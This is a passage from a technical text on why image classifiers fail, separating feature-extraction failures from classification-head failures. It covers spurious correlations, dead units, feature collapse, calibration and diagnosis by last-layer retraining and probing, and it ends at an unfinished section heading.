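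That experiment measures only outputs, so the photo's class might still be present in φ(x) but ignored by the head, which would make this a classification failure. Researchers can help settle the question with probes, which are small models trained to read one property from a network's internal activations. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds, using a method meant to make each round learn something new. Probes recovered much less about the CIFAR photos from the early networks than from the late ones. The early networks therefore represented the photos less well, which is at least a partial extraction failure. In the Waterbirds data, by contrast, the neglected feature was largely available to the head.

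Training may even erase information that was present in the network's outputs before training. Random filters pass on some information about a photo because their outputs depend on it. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) gives a theoretical account in which a network that can classify the training set perfectly from simple features effectively loses the other features. Its tests on the joined pictures were consistent with this but not conclusive.

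Texture bias is a related tendency to rely more on texture than on outline when classifying ordinary photographs. Fur and wrinkled skin can be enough to tell cats from elephants, and small filters can detect them anywhere in the picture. To detect an outline, the network has to combine distant parts of the picture. If texture already gives a low loss, training does little to make the network learn the outline as well. A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant would show which cue a classifier uses, but ordinary test photos would not, because their texture and outline match the same animal.

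More training data sometimes helps a network learn a complex feature instead of a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to writing the shortest possible description of the training labels, including the rule that predicts them. Suppose a complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to write down than a shortcut, but saves 0.1 bits per picture because it makes fewer mistakes. After 100,000 pictures, it has saved as many bits as it added. If the shortcut never fails on the training data, the complex rule saves nothing, and no amount of similar data will be enough. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. The paper also identifies cases in which less data is better, because the complex feature is itself an unreliable cue from the surroundings.

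*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) cites work showing that even untrained networks favour simple functions, and that ReLU seems to be critical for this, so the bias is not a fault in the training procedure. It is also a common explanation for why networks generalise at all, so removing it entirely would be a poor mitigation.

A process-level team could learn from the records of how the dataset was built that the digits and photos match perfectly. With natural pictures, the team would first have to think of both features, which can be as hard as foreseeing the ink marks in the skin-cancer pictures.

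### Units that stop responding

A unit in a ReLU layer first calculates a sum z = w · a + b, where a is the list of its inputs, and then outputs h = max(0, z). If L is the loss, the chain rule gives the gradient for its weights:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · (dh/dz) · a

The middle factor, dh/dz, is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If z is negative for every training picture, the gradient is always zero, and so is the gradient for b. For example, if a unit has a single input between 0 and 1, a weight of 2 and a bias of −3, its z is never above −1. Its output is therefore always 0, and training steps don't change its weight or bias. A dead unit like this also passes no gradient back to the layers before it, as *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work* (2025) points out. Those layers may still change because of other units, which occasionally makes z positive again, but this can't happen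 if they are frozen.

Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, tested what causes units to die in agents that learn Atari games from the screen. The agents' convolutional layers kept fixed random weights. These layers turn each screen into 3,136 numbers and pass them to a trained layer of 64 units. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so all the screens produce similar lists of large numbers. As points, these lists form a tight cluster far from zero. Each unit's boundary between z > 0 and z < 0 starts in a random position and usually misses the whole cluster, so the unit is either always on or always off.

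Subtracting the average screen moves the cluster towards zero without changing the game. In Pong, this raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63. All the agents trained with the subtraction reached a training score of 18 (the maximum is 21) within 5 million steps, while none of the agents with unaltered screens reached it within 50 million.

Norton's other results contradict the idea that dead units are themselves the hazard. In an earlier study, Pong agents with between 3 and 8 live units reached expert play after much longer training. In Breakout, a smaller learning rate kept more units alive but the agents scored lower, possibly because the smaller rate also slowed learning. A dead unit is an extraction failure only if the task needed a feature that the unit would have represented and that no other unit represents. Most of the comparisons rest on one run per setting, with small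 networks and only three games.

The position of the dead units also matters. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) describes a classifier with a ReLU on its output layer, where each class depends on its own unit. A third of those units died, and accuracy averaged 47%. These units belong to the head, so this is strictly a classification failure, but it shows what can happen when a layer has no spare units.

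Many current networks, including most vision transformers, use smoother functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. GELU's slope is generally not zero for negative z, but at z = −5 it is only about −0.000007, so a unit can still be effectively dead. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) therefore uses a different criterion for each activation function to count inactive units. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) found that the problem persists in recent image-based agents, with nearly inactive units building up in the deepest layers of a widely used network called Impala. These units increased only modestly in a variant that averages each final feature map into one number.

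Any count of inactive units depends on the pictures used for it, as *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A unit that is off for all the training pictures could switch on for an unusual one, and it would then affect the result through weights that training had stopped correcting.

A review of preprocessing could have caught the cause of the dead units in Pong, because centring the inputs is decades-old advice. Norton recommends measuring how far the inputs lie from zero, relative to their spread, before training starts. Finding the dead units themselves is already a simple form of internal analysis, though it takes only one pass over the data with a counter on every unit.

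### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives an unfamiliar picture x′ the same features as a familiar picture x, or very similar ones. For example, a road-sign classifier might give a picture of a kitchen the features of a stop sign. The kitchen then lacks the unusual features that a later layer or a monitor could use to raise an alarm. If φ(x′) = φ(x), then g(φ(x′)) = g(φ(x)) for every function g, including the head, its confidence and any novelty detector that reads only φ. If the classifier identifies the stop sign with 95% confidence, it therefore labels the kitchen a stop sign with the same confidence.

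Training on labels pushes features in this direction because only features that help separate the classes reduce the loss. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the network maps all pictures of a class to almost the same point. With four classes, the four points form a regular tetrahedron, which takes up only 3 of the 2,048 dimensions. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), features close to this state make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate from familiar ones. The effect is particularly severe when all the training data come from a single domain, such as one type of medical scan.

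*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a version of this. The theorem divides an input into two independent parts: x_y, which varies with the class, and x_d, which identifies the domain and has the same domain label throughout training. It then considers features z that contain everything needed for the label y and minimise

I(x_d, x_y; z) − β I(z; y),

where I(·; ·) is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β is a constant. This rewards features for predicting the label and penalises them for retaining anything else. The result is I(x_d; z) = 0, which means that the features reveal nothing about the domain. A classifier trained only on chest X-rays would have no feature that distinguishes an X-ray from a holiday photo. Real networks do not minimise this quantity exactly, and the two parts of a picture are seldom independent, so the theorem describes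 a limit. Nor does it directly cover backbones such as DINOv2, which learn without class labels.

In real networks, the internal differences between classes can shrink when the style of the images changes. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) recorded which connections between units carried large values for each class, and measured how much these patterns differed between classes. From ordinary ImageNet photos to ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in other styles, the average difference fell from 0.365 to 0.064 in InceptionV3, from 0.227 to 0.078 in ResNet-50 and from 0.121 to 0.034 in the transformer ViT-B/32. The restyled pictures also stayed close to the patterns of familiar classes. Some of that closeness is desirable, since a drawing of a penguin should produce a pattern similar to that of a penguin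 photo. The shrinking distance between classes is more worrying, although three alternative measures gave inconsistent results even on ordinary photos.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking*, found evidence against a complete collapse. They showed ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 pictures of two subjects that aren't ImageNet classes, with 100 pictures of rangoli (a South Asian decorative art) and 100 microscope images. If the networks had mapped each subject onto one familiar class, its pictures would have had similar features and the same label. Instead, the features varied much more than those of cats, dogs or cars, and the labels were spread over many unrelated classes. The networks' outputs therefore gave some sign that the subjects were unfamiliar, at least across a group of pictures, but a robot has the harder task of judging one picture at a time.

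The same study shows that the loss can be selective. Roads in Turkey produced noticeably different features from roads in India, but sleeping and standing cats were almost indistinguishable on this measure. This is harmless if the task is to recognise cats, but it would be harmful if a robot had to predict whether the animal in its path was about to move.

Collapse is likely when all the training pictures come from one domain, and a process-level analysis can check for this in the data collection record. The team can then add pictures from other domains or test the model on foreseeable inputs from outside the domain, such as billboards and kitchens. But testing one kind of outside input gives little evidence about whether the features of another kind will collapse.

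## Failures of classification when the features are sound

A classifier can also fail when φ(x) holds everything the task needs in a form the head can use. The head may output the wrong class, or a confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. One way to recognise such a classification failure is to test whether another head of the same kind, given the same features, would do better on new pictures. If no such head exists, the problem lies in the extractor.

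### A worked example with two features

Suppose an extractor reduces each photo of a bird to two numbers. The first, b, is +1 if the bird has the shape of a waterbird and −1 if it has the shape of a landbird. The second, g, is +1 if the background is water and −1 if it is land. The head calculates a score s from the two and answers "waterbird" if s is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. Its confidence in that answer is 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)). The table shows the scores that three different heads would give:

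| Picture | b | g | b + 1.5g | 2b + 0.1g | 5b + 7.5g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.9 | −2.5 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | −12.5 |

If the head gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 1.5, a waterbird on land scores −0.5, and the head classifies it as a landbird with 62% confidence. With weights of 2 and 0.1, the same features score +1.9, and the head correctly classifies the bird as a waterbird with 87% confidence. The extractor is the same in both cases, so the error was a classification failure.

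The last column shows the first pair of weights multiplied by five. The predicted labels stay the same, but the waterbird on land now scores −2.5, and the head gives the same wrong answer with 92% confidence. A monitor that flags every prediction below 90% confidence would catch the error with the original weights but miss it with the larger ones.

As with the stop signs and trees, the training loss is nearly the same for the good head and the bad one. If 95% of the photos show a bird against its usual background, the average loss is 0.117 for the good head, which has weights of 2 on the bird and 0.1 on the background, and 0.124 for the bad head, which has weights of 1 and 1.5.

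### Why the background gets any weight

Training can use the background even though shape alone gives the right label every time in this example. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied these four cases in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The linear classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin ignores the background, but gradient descent, the usual training method, moves towards that classifier extremely slowly.

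The classifier starts relying on the background at the first training step. Let y be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. While both weights are zero, every photo has equal influence on them, so each weight grows in proportion to the average of y times its feature. For shape, that average is 1. For the background, it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the share of photos in which background and bird match. With p = 95%, the background starts with 0.9 times the weight of the shape. Later steps reduce this ratio, but the steps get smaller as the classifier grows more confident. The ratio falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires roughly squaring the time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

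Nagarajan and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. They took a balanced set of pictures and copied the ones in which a spurious feature matched the label until those pictures outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

With real pictures, there is a second reason a linear classifier relies on the background. The more pictures it must separate, the larger the weights it needs. It can keep its weights smaller by using the background for the many pictures where the background matches the label, and the core features only for the few exceptions. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the core-feature weights needed to separate all the pictures, and ‖w_min‖ the size needed for the exceptions alone. Under the study's assumptions, the widest-margin classifier gives the background a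 weight of at least 1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖). If the exceptions need only 4% as much weight, the background's weight is at least 0.6, so even unlimited training would not remove this reliance on the background.

The background can also get more influence than the shape if the extractor represents it with larger numbers. If g is ±B instead of ±1, the first step changes its weight B times as much, and the head then multiplies that weight by an input B times as large. With B = 1.3 and p = 95%, the background starts with 1.3² × 0.9 ≈ 1.5 times the influence of the shape, the same ratio as in the bad head above.

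In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a more extreme case. Their linear model received one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. When the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of new examples, the model's accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the rest. Its training loss was already about 10⁻⁹, so the failure was not due to stopping training too early.

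One proposed remedy is a loss that pushes every example towards the same margin instead of rewarding larger and larger margins. In the bird example, a waterbird scores w_b + w_g on water and w_b − w_g on land, and these scores are equal only if w_g is zero.

If φ(x) contains the core feature, developers can repair this failure by retraining only the head on a set of pictures in which the type of bird isn't correlated with the background.

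### Bias towards frequent classes

A dataset of road signs might contain 10,000 speed limit signs and 100 no-entry signs. During training, each picture pushes the weights of its own class towards its features and the weights of the other classes away from them. A frequent class gets many more pushes towards its features, so its weights tend to have a larger norm, or overall size, as *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) found.

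Ignoring the bias, the score of class k is ‖w_k‖ · ‖φ(x)‖ · cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the features φ(x) and the class weights w_k. Suppose a picture of a no-entry sign has ‖φ(x)‖ = 5, with a cosine of 0.8 for "no entry" and 0.5 for "speed limit". The features point more towards the right class, but if the weight norms are 1 and 2 respectively, the scores are 4 and 5, and the head outputs "speed limit".

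*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) tested several repairs that leave the extractor unchanged. One retrains the head on a sample in which all classes are equally common. Another discards the trained head and picks the class whose average feature vector is nearest. A third needs no training and divides each w_k by ‖w_k‖^τ, where τ sets how far to even out the norms. With τ = 1, the scores in the example become 4 for "no entry" and 2.5 for "speed limit", so the head classifies the sign correctly.

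*Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) reports that these repairs improve accuracy, particularly on rare classes. It also notes that they assume imbalance mainly harms the head and leaves the features intact. A hundred pictures may be too few for the extractor to learn what sets a no-entry sign apart, in which case no new head will help. If no-entry signs are as rare on the road as in the training data, a bias towards speed limits is partly justified, and removing it will cause some extra errors on common signs. Safety engineers may accept those errors because missing a no-entry sign can be much more dangerous.

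### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort n predictions into M bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin B_m with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 predictions with 70% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. This average does not show that all of the error comes from the predictions made with 95% confidence. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on the number of bins and tends to be too high.

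Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were much too confident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making the scores larger, which has the same effect as multiplying the weights by five in the bird example. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that even logistic regression, a very simple classifier, is overconfident when it has few parameters and plenty of data.

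Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the scores by one number T before the softmax:

softmax((Wφ(x) + b)/T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on pictures they kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. In the bird example, T = 5 brings the score from −2.5 back to −0.5 and the confidence from 92% to 62%. The label stays wrong, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which one is highest. Temperature scaling therefore corrects the confidence by changing only the head, and doesn't affect accuracy.

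Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the comparison with newer models. These are some results from the two studies:

| Study | Model | Test pictures | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Hekler and colleagues | Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% |
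| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The figure for ConvNeXt is high for the opposite reason to ResNet-110's. ConvNeXt and two other recent models, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence suggested. Underconfidence is usually the safer error, although a robot that gives too little weight to its camera's output may stop or hand over control unnecessarily.

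Temperature scaling is less reliable when the pictures are corrupted. Hekler and colleagues chose T on clean ImageNet pictures and then tested the models on pictures with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. For EVA, temperature scaling made ECE worse by 1.8 points at level 4 and by 3.4 points at level 5, probably because T had raised the model's confidence to match its accuracy on clean pictures, and the corruptions then lowered that accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar reversal in models for satellite images, where temperature scaling increased ECE once artificial cloud reached the fourth level of severity.

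*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) addresses this by making the correction depend on the picture. The method measures how far φ(x) lies from the features of the training data and, as the distance grows, gradually replaces the model's scores with a vaguer fallback prediction. It improved calibration on shifted data without changing the trained network, but it can only respond to changes that affect the features.

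The calibration of current vision models therefore depends heavily on the task. On familiar ImageNet pictures, a single-number correction reduces the calibration error to about 2 points. In medical imaging, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, and that calibration again got worse as pictures became more corrupted, even for the newer models. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) found that every confidence method it compared was overconfident on the hardest image-based questions for vision-language models.

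Some published figures also look better than they should. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) tested four common networks on brain scans. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2.3% and 3.8% when no patient appeared in both the training and test data, but between 0.3% and 0.9% when patients could appear in both. Very high confidence is also hard to check. In *ADS-C* (2026), strong classifiers gave their chosen class a probability above 99.999% on at least half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. This would be justified only if fewer than one in 100,000 such answers were wrong, and the standard test set of 10,000 pictures is too small to confirm that.

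### Growing confidence far from the training data

Confidence can also rise without limit as an input moves away from anything the network has seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks that use ReLU. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Every ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network up to the softmax is one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a.
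2. The on-off patterns divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it never returns.
3. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards along a straight line, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one of them for good.
4. From then on, the scores are αVx + a. Unless two classes tie exactly, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α, and the softmax pushes the highest probability towards 100%.

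For example, if the scores of two classes differ by 0.1α, confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. Dividing the scores by a temperature slows the growth of this gap but doesn't stop it, so confidence still approaches 100% as α increases.

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied pictures of random noise by a factor α until each network was 99.9% confident. The median α ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of these inputs are not real pictures, because their pixel values exceed a camera's maximum. But when the researchers cut the values back to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the inputs. Other kinds of input have no such maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only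 part of the input grows, such as how far ahead a network must predict a patient's condition.

This is a classification failure if the features grow along with the input. Their size is then a sign that something is unusual, but the head converts it into confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that changing the last layer can put a limit on it. Instead of one fixed list of weights, they use a bell-shaped distribution of weights with mean μ and covariance Σ, and average over it. With two classes, the score becomes approximately

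z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

For large φ, the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, so z levels off. With a single feature and both μ and Σ equal to 1, confidence never exceeds 83%.

This change lowered a ten-class CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 from 98.7% to 17.4%. On ordinary test pictures, confidence fell only from 97.1% to 92.8%. But for the network trained on handwritten digits, average confidence on the noise stayed at 99.9%, and fell to 55.6% only when Kristiadi and colleagues applied a similar method to all the layers. Changing the head alone therefore often, but not always, repairs this failure.

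Many newer networks avoid the unlimited growth by using layer normalisation, which rescales a list of activations to a standard average and spread. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer with this step just before its output passes only bounded numbers to the last layer. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average output bounded after training. Bounded scores can still produce excessive confidence, because with two classes a gap of only 7 between the scores gives 99.9% confidence.

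### Objects that are not on the list

The four-sign classifier must divide 100% among four signs, even for a picture of a kitchen, so at least one sign always gets 25% or more. It can easily get much more, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 give the first sign 92%. Scores of −6, −9, −10 and −10 also give it 92%, so the output doesn't show that all four scores were low, which could mean that the picture fits none of the signs.

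Hein and colleagues measured this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles. The network's average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 80% on pictures of house numbers. Rejecting pictures below a confidence threshold would help somewhat, since a random CIFAR-10 test picture gets higher confidence than a random house-number picture 85% of the time. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

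Developers can add an "other" class, but *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out that they can't train the network on every unknown object. The paper's alternative, OpenMax, compares a picture's scores with the typical pattern for each known class and moves probability to "unknown" if they don't match. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score is certain to dominate far from the training data. That guarantee doesn't cover an unfamiliar road sign that looks much like a familiar one.

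Unknown objects that resemble the training classes are hard to detect even when developers retrain the whole network. Hein and colleagues trained a version of their CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but it stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose everyday objects look more like the training pictures. A new head or rejection rule can overcome the limits of a closed list of classes only if φ(x) distinguishes the unknown object from the known classes, and feature collapse removes that difference.

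## How to tell which stage failed

A wrong label doesn't show whether the extractor or the head caused it, but engineers can find out by training a new head on the same features.

### The procedure

The test starts from a suspected spurious feature, such as the background behind a bird. The team sorts its pictures into groups by label and background, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Measure accuracy on each group. Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the classifier usually does worst where bird and background don't match.
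2. Freeze the extractor, so that φ(x) stays the same for every picture. Discard the head and train a new one of the same kind on pictures in which all four groups are equally common, so the background no longer helps to predict the label.
3. Measure worst-group accuracy on new pictures. If it rises to about the level of a network trained without the spurious correlation, the head was at fault.
4. If it stays low, train a nonlinear probe on the same frozen features, such as a small network with one hidden layer. If the probe succeeds, φ(x) holds the information in a form that a linear head can't use, as with the two indicator lights of the car ahead.
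5. If the probe fails too, the information is probably missing from φ(x). Probes on earlier layers can help show where it disappears.

Steps 4 and 5 both indicate an extraction failure. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, adding a layer to the head may be enough to repair it. Otherwise, the team has to retrain or redesign the extractor.

Researchers call step 2 last-layer retraining. Its best-known version, deep feature reweighting, comes from *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022).

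### Birds on the wrong background

Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos cut out and pasted onto pictures of land or water. It has about 4,800 training pictures, and the background matches the bird in 95% of them. The smallest of the four groups has only 56 pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on several versions of this data. They then tested each network on birds with backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

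| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When bird type and background were 100% correlated, the training data had no waterbirds on land, and the network misclassified most of the pictures in its worst group. With the background removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone, so it had still learned the features of the birds.

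The last row shows that a drop in accuracy alone is not enough to diagnose a shortcut. The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet other backgrounds lowered its accuracy to 75.2%, probably because they were unfamiliar.

Retraining the head gives more direct evidence. On the standard Waterbirds data, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head on about 500 pictures, with all four groups equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as for the network trained on pictures whose backgrounds matched the birds only half the time. When they removed both mismatched groups from the extractor's training data and used them only to retrain the head, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. The network could not have learned to recognise birds from the 500 pictures alone, because retraining every layer from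 scratch on them gave only 35.6%.

The features of the birds came largely from ImageNet, however. An ImageNet extractor with no Waterbirds training reached 88.7% with a new head. An extractor trained from random weights on Waterbirds alone reached 6.9% with its original head and 53.9% with a new one, where guessing would give 50%. The same architecture and dataset therefore produced a classification failure with ImageNet pretraining and mainly an extraction failure without it. A team that trains its own extractor on a small dataset can't assume it will get the favourable Waterbirds result.

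### Controls

A new head might improve accuracy only because it was trained on new images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining heads on held-out data with different mixtures of groups. When the mixture matched the original training data, the new head was no better than the old one. The benefit came mainly from better group balance, which supports the diagnosis that the original head gave the background too much weight. A team can run the same comparison by training one new head on balanced data and another on an unbalanced sample of the same size.

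An untrained network is a useful control because random filters already pass on a good deal of information. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained linear probes on the features of networks with random weights, using pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A probe accuracy of 60% on a trained AlexNet would therefore not be evidence that training had produced a feature for letters.

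Whether a feature came from training or from the random starting weights doesn't affect the diagnosis of which stage failed, as long as the head can use it. Comparing the trained network with the untrained one is more informative when probes score lower on the trained one. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on pictures whose shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. After training, probes could decode colour almost perfectly, but in some layers they decoded shape less well than before. Training had made the extractor worse at representing a feature relevant to the task.

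Another control guards against a probe that solves the task by itself. A picture's pixels contain everything the network could know about it, so a large enough probe could learn to recognise birds from the raw pixels, and its success would show nothing about the features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk for probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. Since a random label has nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. The gap between the real and the random task is called selectivity:

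| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at the real task, but far better at memorising. The nonlinear probe in step 4 should therefore be small, and the team should report its selectivity along with its accuracy. For Waterbirds, a similar control would assign each bird species at random to class A or B. A separate check gives each picture its own random label. Accuracy on new pictures should then fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the same pictures are probably in both the training and test sets.

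*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for such baselines but criticises this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives a word the same label, so the best possible model simply memorises the labels. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how artificial the control is. It is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents it as a way to tell whether a representation really encodes a property.

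Newer controls are closer to the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. For Waterbirds, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among pictures with the same background.

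### A feature that the new head could not recover

Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case in which retraining the head failed. Each of their Dominoes pictures has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half determines the label. They trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights. When the top digit matched the label in every training picture, the network showed extreme simplicity bias: it relied completely on that digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%.

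They then trained a new head on pictures in which the halves were unrelated. If the digit had matched the label in 95% or 99% of the original training pictures, the new head recognised the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it still did well when the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks.

A further control helps to interpret these results. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an extractor only on the simple digits and then gave it a new head for the complete pictures. This head had to make do with features learned for telling 0 from 1. It reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. At 100% correlation, the extractors trained on complete pictures compared with it as follows:

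- For 7 and 9, they allowed 99%, so training had added useful features.
- For coats and dresses, they did about as well as the digit-only extractor. The information was available to a new head, but there was no sign that the network had learned anything specific to clothes.
- For cars and trucks, they also did about as well as the digit-only extractor, which here means not much better than guessing.

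The failure on the vehicles was therefore in extraction. Tests of outputs had not shown whether a network that relies on the digit still has usable features of the photo. In this dataset, the network had no features of the vehicles that a new linear head could use. The information may have been missing altogether, or present in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read. A small change during data collection could have prevented the failure, because exceptions in 1% of the training pictures were enough for the extractor to learn the vehicles.

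### When both stages share the fault

Many cases lie between these extremes. In another of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, the colour of a handwritten digit always matched its class in training. Retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, but a network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%. The head was responsible for most of the failure, but the features were also flawed.

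Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, turned this kind of comparison into a formula. Let E(head, extractor) be the error rate on test pictures without the spurious correlation. Write h and f for a head and extractor trained without the correlation, h′ and f′ for a pair trained with it, and h* for a head trained without it on top of f′. The extra error that the correlation causes is then

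E(h′, f′) − E(h, f) = [E(h′, f′) − E(h*, f′)] + [E(h*, f′) − E(h, f)].

The first bracket is the error that a new head removes, and the second is the error that remains because of the extractor. A ResNet-18 had an error rate of 18.2% on a version of Waterbirds with an almost perfect correlation, compared with 2.1% without the correlation. A new head removed about 10.8 of the 16.1 points of difference, or 67%. Across the study's four architectures, this share ranged from 67% to 80%.

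Tsoy and Konstantinov also ran the reverse comparison, keeping an extractor trained without the shortcut and training only the head on the correlated pictures. For the same ResNet-18, this caused just 0.4% of the extra error, apparently because the extractor gave the head little information about the background to rely on. So a new head would have removed two thirds of the extra error, but a better extractor would have prevented nearly all of it. The procedure shows which repair works, but not necessarily where the failure began.

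### Skin lesions and a hidden shortcut

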